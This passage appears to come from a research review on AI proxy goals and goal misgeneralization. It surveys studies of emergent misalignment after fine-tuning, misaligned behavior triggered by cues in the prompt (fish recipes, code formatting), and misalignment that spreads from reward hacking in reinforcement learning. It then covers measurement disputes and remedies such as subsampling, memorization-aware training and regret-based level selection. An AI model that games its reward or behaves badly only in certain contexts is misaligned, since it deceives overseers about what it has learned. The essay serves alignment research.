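Even models that learn the general solution do not apply it equally to every prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's internal representations of 822 real user prompts were from the average for the training data. They chose prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.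 For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance may not be the only cause.

Format also mattered when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also dispute the claim by Soligo and colleagues that different datasets produce the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). So the broad solution may apply mainly across prompts of a similar kind. If good behavior spreads in the same way, what a model learns from a few exceptions could carry over to similar situations but weaken in less similar ones.

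### Behavior that depends on cues in the prompt

In real training data, harmful examples are usually mixed with good ones. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient only if it also contained fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes, then asked the models ordinary questions and versions of the same questions that mentioned the sea.

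None of these models gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But the GPT-4o model trained on 20% fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

The model learned a rule tied to a context, and within that context the bad behavior spread beyond cooking. Training made only one pass through the data, and the test questions were not about recipes, so the model was not repeating memorized examples.

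The second dataset mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But adding an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the code examples, raised the rate to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 43.3%.

The good conversations may have had the same effect as the penalty used by Soligo and colleagues, discouraging the general solution and encouraging the model to learn a condition. But in the medical experiments, mixing in good advice from other fields did not prevent broad misalignment when bad advice made up a sixth of the data. Perhaps code and conversation are easier to tell apart than two kinds of advice. The fish recipes fit this explanation less well, because they differed from the other recipes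 only in the fish.

Further training on good behavior can leave some misaligned behavior in place. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, the models could pass the standard test questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts saying that the bad behavior is acceptable in that setting. This removed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but instructions of a similar form could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. Training the model on responses it had written itself reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

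Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern too. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to exploit flaws in how a program scored their work in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Dubiński and colleagues report that one such model remained misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback. If that later training consists only of conversations, it may not correct the model's behavior in agentic tasks, where the model carries out a series of actions with tools.

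*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the spread of misalignment from reward hacking, using a simple open-source environment, and finds that inoculation prompting reduces it. The researchers also trained the model on synthetic documents meant to break the association between reward hacking and other bad behavior. The model seemed to have accepted the documents' claims, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. Similar documents did affect what the model learned when they were used to introduce a new association instead of overriding an old one. Associations from pretraining may therefore be hard to displace, whether they favor the intended goal or a proxy.

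The initial reward hacking is a case of reward misspecification, since it earns the reward the program actually gives. Its spread to other tasks could reflect a proxy goal, a general habit or a context-dependent rule. Misalignment later persisted in only some contexts, which suggests a context-dependent rule, but we can't tell from this whether the model pursues a goal within those contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that compares different kinds of test directly. Between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly. They used neither set for a third copy. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning, with no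 safety training.

The models differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, and they differed less on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less closely related. On most conversational tests, the models trained on good documents and on bad documents scored about the same, and the three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly. Training on the documents mostly affected answers to similar questions, and there was no sign that what the models learned had become a goal they pursued elsewhere.

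Commercial models also react to accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* describes a test from early 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. An automated search found similar failures in models from several developers, and they usually persisted when the prompts were each reworded in 20 ways. The paper traces such behavior in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to correlations in the fine-tuning data, many of which survived later reinforcement learning. Because the behavior carries over to reworded prompts, it looks more like a rule tied to a cue than a memorized response.

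### Disputes over measurement

In most studies of emergent misalignment, researchers ask the fine-tuned model a small set of open-ended questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the response format, the judge model and the thresholds. A model may also give a harmful answer because fine-tuning has made it less capable.

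Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how easily training data can mislead researchers as well. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so length was a spurious feature in the experiment. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again. The study covers only one model and mainly one dataset, but it shows why a fast change in behavior is weak evidence that a model has learned a different goal.

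Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these effects with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and did not test any model on items from the field it had trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it.

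Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. One might give more dangerous advice while another became more deceptive. An overall rate therefore can't show that two models have learned the same proxy goal, or that either has a goal at all. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on even the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers.

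The direction of a change may be more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares misaligned models before and after further training and recalculates the results at five thresholds, from 20 to 40. At each threshold, more than 96% of the 75 training runs changed in the same direction, with misalignment almost always falling. Dubiński and colleagues likewise compare the same model's answers to prompts with and without a cue. That comparison depends less on the exact threshold than an estimate of the percentage of misaligned answers does, though an answer's format could still affect the judge's score.

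### Reinforcement learning can choose between rules

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of judge by using multiple-choice questions. They labeled each question A or B and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Each response begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which rule the model was following.

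After fine-tuning, the model answered as each of the two characters about half the time. Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero.

The model had learned a rule tied to a label, and reinforcement learning made that rule dominant. This is not memorization, because the model still had the knowledge it needed for B and the test questions were new. The researchers built refusal into both characters, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make such a rule dominant, but not that ordinary training would create one.

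A simple model of the process treats the language model as a mixture of fixed policies. If policy *i* has weight $w_i$ and average training reward $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture, then gradient ascent changes the logit $\eta_i$, which determines the weight, at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Policies that earn less than the best policy lose weight until they have almost none. If several policies earn the same maximum reward, those that start with more weight grow faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between the weights of two such policies keeps moving in favor of the one that started with more.

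This matters for memorized exceptions because a policy that pursues the intended goal earns the same reward as one that pursues a proxy but has memorized every training exception. Suppose the first starts with a weight of 20%, the second with 30%, and a policy that always fails with 50%. Solving the equations shows that by the time the failing policy has dropped to 1%, the intended goal has 17% and the proxy with memorized exceptions has 82%. The proxy gained on the intended goal only because it started with more weight, since both earned the same reward. If their initial weights were swapped, the intended goal would gain instead. Training a real network can also change the policies themselves, so this calculation only illustrates one way in which earlier training could determine the outcome.

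Barzdukas and colleagues extended the experiment to 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. Reinforcement learning on three labels selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy was about 60% on those labels and zero on the others.

Another version used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model toward the policy that stopped at 2025, and then training on 2026 questions shifted it toward the one that stopped at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero, but none of the available policies answered them. The experiment still shows how a developer could correct each failure as it appears without making the next one less likely.

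### The effects of exception share and model size

In the insecure-code experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment on prompts with a coding cue generally rose with the share of bad examples, but it appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. For GPT-4o, the misalignment rate was 22.3% when 20% of the examples were bad and 25.0% when 90% were bad, so most of the effect was present when good examples were a large majority. For individual questions, the rate sometimes fell as the share of bad examples rose. The researchers trained additional models at three of the shares and concluded that chance did not explain these reversals.

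Those experiments vary the share of harmful examples in otherwise good data, while the memorization hypothesis concerns rare good examples that contradict a proxy. The same learning process could tie good behavior to a context, but not necessarily at the same shares, since pretraining may make some behaviors easier to learn than others.

Model size shows no consistent trend either. With "no answer" as the preferred response, Shuieh and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning hurt the largest model most:

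| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 44.2% → 12.2% | 26.7% → 26.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 48.2% → 13.3% | 31.3% → 25.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 47.2% → 7.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |

Barzdukas and colleagues suspect that larger models may be more robust, but they call the evidence across all the tasks inconclusive. They repeated their two-character experiment with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero in every run, so greater size did not prevent the failure in this experiment.

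None of these experiments compares accuracy on the exceptional training examples with accuracy on new examples from the same context, so they can't show whether a larger model memorizes more exceptions.

The nearest evidence comes from a small test in which Soligo and colleagues trained adapters repeatedly on a handful of bad medical answers. A rank-1 adapter could learn from about four examples without becoming broadly misaligned, while a rank-32 adapter could learn from between 15 and 25. We would expect this if a larger adapter could memorize more examples before it had to use the general solution. But these models also gave bad medical advice much less often than those trained on the full dataset, and some of their misaligned answers were entirely in Mandarin. They may instead have learned too little from so few examples to become broadly misaligned.

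## Finding and correcting a proxy that training performance hides

A system may have memorized the training situations in which a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, so good behavior in those situations is weak evidence about which one it has learned. A developer who suspects a proxy needs to test the system in new situations of the same kind.

Suppose two mice train on the same fixed set of mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of them. One mouse learns to find cheese, while the other learns to go to the corner and memorizes the exceptions. The invented figures below show how often each finds the cheese.

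| Mazes | Mouse that pursues the cheese | Mouse that pursues the corner, with memorized exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training mazes | 99% | 99% |
| Odd training mazes | 99% | 99% |
| New ordinary mazes | 98% | 98% |
| New odd mazes | 95% | 10% |
| New mazes in the training mixture | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Only new odd mazes clearly distinguish a mouse that pursues the cheese from one that pursues the corner. If we start out thinking that the two types are equally likely, we should still think so after watching a mouse succeed in a thousand odd training mazes. One success in a new odd maze makes the odds 9.5 to 1 that it pursues the cheese, and one failure makes them 18 to 1 that it pursues the corner. Odd mazes are so rare that an average over all new mazes hides most of the difference. Bayat and colleagues likewise recommend testing classifiers on held-out examples, particularly from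 the minority groups.

The new situations should also differ from one another. Otherwise, a system could pass with a rule tied to one context, like the assistant that criticized bad business plans but nothing else.

Holding out rare examples for testing leaves fewer for training, and the test may still be imprecise. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. Holding out half leaves 28 for training, and an accuracy of 60% measured on the other 28 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A maze generator can produce as many unusual mazes as we need, but for a language model someone may have to write each test case.

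### Matching the remedy to the cause

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not why the proxy survived training, and each remedy addresses a different cause.

| Why the proxy survives | Possible remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has no distinguishing situations | Generate some | Developers may not know what to generate |
| Failures are too rare to matter | Reweighting, longer training, or choosing situations by how badly the system does in them | The effect can end once the system has fitted the examples |
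| The proxy leaves fewer exceptions to memorize | Subsampling | Too little data may remain to learn the task |
| Memorization has removed the training loss | Use held-out errors to guide training | Mislabeled examples look like exceptions |
| The network represents the core feature but gives it little weight | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The network may not represent the feature well enough |

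Reweighting strengthens a weak incentive, but the weights stop mattering once a large classifier has fitted the counterexamples. Subsampling instead removes majority examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. On CelebA, this left Sagawa and colleagues with 3.4% of the training pictures. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Making the model larger lowered worst-group error with subsampling but raised it with reweighting.

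We can see why by counting exceptions in their artificial dataset of 3,000 points. The smallest groups have 150 points each, so subsampling leaves 600 points. A rule that uses only the core features gets about 95 of these wrong, and a rule that uses only the spurious features gets 300 wrong. In the full dataset, the core rule gets about 476 points wrong and the spurious rule gets 300 wrong, so the spurious rule leaves fewer points to memorize.

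Subsampling can remove the advantage of the spurious feature without making the classifier learn the core feature. In the earlier example based on the work of Puli and colleagues, with 10,000 noise features and 100 minority points, reducing the majority to 100 points as well leaves the spurious feature with no weight. But memorizing all 200 points adds only about 0.02 to the squared norm, while fitting them with the core feature alone adds 1. The smallest-norm solution therefore gives the core feature a weight of about 0.02, and by this calculation it labels only 56% of new examples correctly.

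Something similar could happen to the mouse. If 1,000 of its 100,000 training mazes are odd, balancing the two kinds leaves only 2,000 mazes. Game-playing agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, so the mouse might lose much of its ability to navigate along with its proxy.

Ordinary subsampling also requires a group label for every training example. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, choose a subset without such labels. They cannot simply pick the pictures that a network finds hard, because common measures of difficulty mostly reflect the background. Analyzing a simplified network, they prove that early in training the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, on majority examples and above it on minority examples, provided that

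$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here α is the share of majority examples, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. When α is 90%, the spurious feature has to be only 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

Fazla and Hashemi measure the two kinds of difficulty separately by training two networks. The first exaggerates the bias by giving more weight to the examples it already fits best. The second is then trained to capture what the first does not account for. They score each picture once for its background and once for the bird, and use both scores to select the training pictures. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

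### Using held-out errors during training

Bayat and colleagues keep all the data and change the loss instead. For each example, their method, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from networks that were not trained on that example to set how much the new classifier still has to learn from it.

The method first trains two auxiliary networks, one on each half of a random split of the training set, in a way that encourages them to rely on the spurious feature. Every picture then has a prediction from a network that did not train on it and so cannot have memorized it. For a waterbird on land, this prediction will often be "landbird".

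Next, the method calibrates these predictions by checking how they relate to the true labels across the training set. If $y^{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out prediction, the calibrated probability of label *y* is

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\sum_{y^{\text{ho}}}p(y\mid y^{\text{ho}})\,p(y^{\text{ho}}\mid x)$$

Finally, it trains a new classifier *f* and adds the logarithm of this probability to the classifier's outputs before computing the loss:

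$$\mathcal L_{\text{MAT}}=\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log\bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Suppose the calibrated probabilities for pictures with a land background are 90% landbird and 10% waterbird, and *f* starts out neutral. The loss is then 0.11 on a landbird on land and 2.30 on a waterbird on land. Without the shift, it would be 0.69 on both. The new classifier gains little by learning that land suggests a landbird, because the shift already supplies that information. To give the waterbird on land a 90% probability of being a waterbird, *f* has to favor that label by 4.4 on the logit scale, which is 2.2 to cancel the shift and another 2.2 to reach 90%.

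With unlimited data, this can remove the background from the classifier altogether. Assume that the held-out predictions reflect only the background *a*, and that bird and background are independent once we know the label. Then

$$p(y\mid \text{bird},a)\propto p(\text{bird}\mid y)\,p(y\mid a)$$

The shift provides log *p*(*y* | *a*), so the best *f* is log *p*(bird | *y*) plus a constant, which doesn't depend on the background.

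With limited data, the new classifier could still memorize the waterbirds on land. A fixed shift, like a fixed weight, also matters less as the margins grow, which is probably one reason early stopping is important. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves. The groups are either known from labels or inferred from the auxiliary networks' mistakes.

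The table gives worst-group accuracy. The column for ordinary training uses known groups in the validation set.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAT, groups known in validation | MAT, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 68.1% |

MAT was not the best method on every dataset. Two other methods that use group labels only for validation exceeded 90% on Waterbirds. Without any group labels, MAT did barely better on CivilComments than ordinary training, which reached 67.2%. Another method reached 72.2% under the same conditions. MAT also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 90.4%.

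MAT appears to reduce memorization. On Waterbirds, self-influence scores were lower overall after MAT than after ordinary training, and they were similar for majority and minority pictures.

### Choosing levels by regret

An agent's designers can often generate new situations, so they can look for ones in which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

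$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret instead imagines an adversary that chooses the distribution Λ on which the policy has the most regret, and then looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Their Theorem 2 guarantees that a policy within ε of this minimum has a return in deployment within ε of the best possible. This is because a policy that observes the level can respond optimally to each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

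In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.02, the policy that pursued the corner survived because distinguishing levels were rare in training, so it lost at most 0.01. An adversary would give that policy only distinguishing levels, where it loses more than 0.5, far outside the tolerance.

The theorem also rules out memorized exceptions if the adversary can choose levels the agent has never trained on. If the adversary can choose only from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only that set.

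An adversary that looked for low returns would be less useful than one that looked for high regret. Every policy gets zero return in a maze where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, so the low-return adversary could keep choosing such mazes, which would reveal nothing about the mouse's goal. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that approximate the adversary. The first, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. At some steps it samples new levels from the training distribution and estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them. At other steps it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels to produce similar new ones.

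Both algorithms need an estimate of the best achievable return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Another solves the level exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible in these small mazes but not in most real tasks.

In the corner game, both regret-based algorithms avoided misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so at lower shares. Standard training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. In the test that moved the cheese around one maze, agents trained with the more advanced methods also found it on more squares.

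In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return by chance. If an agent usually opens one of three reachable chests in a level and has never opened more, its estimated regret is near zero even though it could have done much better. ACCEL then passes over the levels the agent most needs to practice.

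The other failure occurs when the algorithm never finds distinguishing levels. Level replay can only store levels it has sampled, and the standard version of ACCEL used edits that never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. As distinguishing levels became rarer in the training distribution, both algorithms played them less often. With edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original distribution contained none.

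### Would replaying a fixed set work?

These experiments kept adding new levels to the store. If an agent instead trained on a small fixed set, regret-based replay might behave much like reweighting. At first, the algorithm would favor odd mazes because the mouse failed in them. With enough practice, the mouse could memorize where to go in each one. Its regret would fall to zero and the algorithm would stop favoring them, but the mouse might still go to the corner in new odd mazes.

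This prediction is untested. It assumes that memorizing the mazes is easier for the network than learning to look for cheese, and repeated practice on odd mazes might teach it to look for cheese anyway. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing regret on the stored odd mazes with regret on new ones. They could also compare plain replay with ACCEL on the same fixed starting set. If plain replay led to memorization, moving the cheese or the walls should help, because a memorized response would often fail in the edited maze.

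### A core feature that the network has learned but barely uses

These remedies are meant to change what the whole network learns, but sometimes the network has already learned the right feature, as Izmailov and colleagues found. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds against plain gray.

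| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The last network was trained without counterexamples, but it could still recognize the birds when nothing misleading surrounded them. All three networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and much of their ability to recognize birds may have come from that.

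Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed the spurious feature, a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle, depending on the task. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. But a new linear classifier trained on a network's internal features could recover the harder digit or the clothing with high accuracy, though not the vehicles. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, it could recover the core feature well in all three tasks.

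Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on a small balanced dataset, as Izmailov and colleagues also did. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. With the language model BERT, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer works much better on held-out data than on the original training data. Memorization could help explain this. If a network has fitted the training counterexamples, its internal features may separate them by details peculiar to those examples, so a new last layer trained on the same data could make the same mistake as the old one.

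Later work shows that held-out data are not enough by themselves. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance between groups in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They argue that some methods that seem to work without group labels do so because they balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network gets wrong.

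Their measurements also give us reason not to take the max-margin theory too literally. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the new last layers had not reached the max-margin solution, and a group's smallest margin did not predict accuracy on that group well.

Retraining may not remove all of the spurious feature's influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on pictures of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). In the training data, colored patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the neurons that the new last layer still used responded to the patch when there was one and to the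 lesion otherwise. Retraining the last layer can reduce such a neuron's weight, but it cannot separate the two features.

A network may also lose the core feature before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier to features selected from all layers, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

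If an agent's network also represented the intended goal without using it, a little training on new, balanced situations might correct its behavior. But none of these studies retrained an agent. For the mouse, the new last layer would have to turn a representation of the cheese into correct moves from every square, which requires more from that representation than choosing between two labels does.

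### What the remedies assume

All of these methods need either some knowledge of the proxy or a reliable signal in the cases that expose it.

| Remedy | What developers must know about the proxy | What must be reliable | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and subsampling by group | Which training examples contradict it | Labels on those examples | Text classifiers |
| Memorization-aware training | Nothing during training, though group labels help in choosing when to stop | Labels, especially on unusual examples | Text classifiers |
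| Minimax regret | Nothing, if the method can find distinguishing levels | The reward in those levels and the estimate of the best return | None in these experiments |
| Last-layer retraining | Enough to balance a small held-out set | Labels in that set | BERT classifiers |
| Editing the fine-tuning data | Which pattern to remove | The edited examples | Tülu 3, which writes free text |

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods in this field use group labels to tune their settings, even methods that train without them and so appear to need no knowledge of the spurious feature. A developer who has never thought of a particular proxy can't label a validation set for it.

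Errors in the reward are more serious for methods that seek out failures. If the engineer who labels code misses only the subtle bugs, a system that judges code correctly would appear to have high regret on those cases, and regret-based training would push it toward the engineer's mistakes. Memorization-aware training has a similar weakness, because a mislabeled picture can look like a counterexample that deserves more attention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, but they suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in those levels.

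The tests on text classifiers are encouraging but limited, since those models choose among a few labels. *Chunky Post-Training* examines a model that writes free text, Tülu 3, which tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part math questions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of examples with the phrase and similar examples from which they had removed it. The model never used the phrase if the fine-tuning data did not contain it. Otherwise, how often it used the phrase depended on the mixture. Editing the data worked because the researchers knew exactly what to remove, and the experiment does not test whether the same approach would remove a proxy goal rather than a verbal habit.

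Developers could apply regret to language models by choosing prompts on which a model's best attempt earns much more reward than its average attempt. This would direct training toward situations that the model can handle but usually doesn't. Like the estimator in keys and chests, this method would miss prompts on which every attempt fails, because their estimated regret would be zero.

If, before deployment, developers cannot find or create situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the methods based on training data cannot correct the proxy directly. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking. Such an agent would need to recognize that a maze is unfamiliar even when it differs from thousands of others only in where the cheese is.
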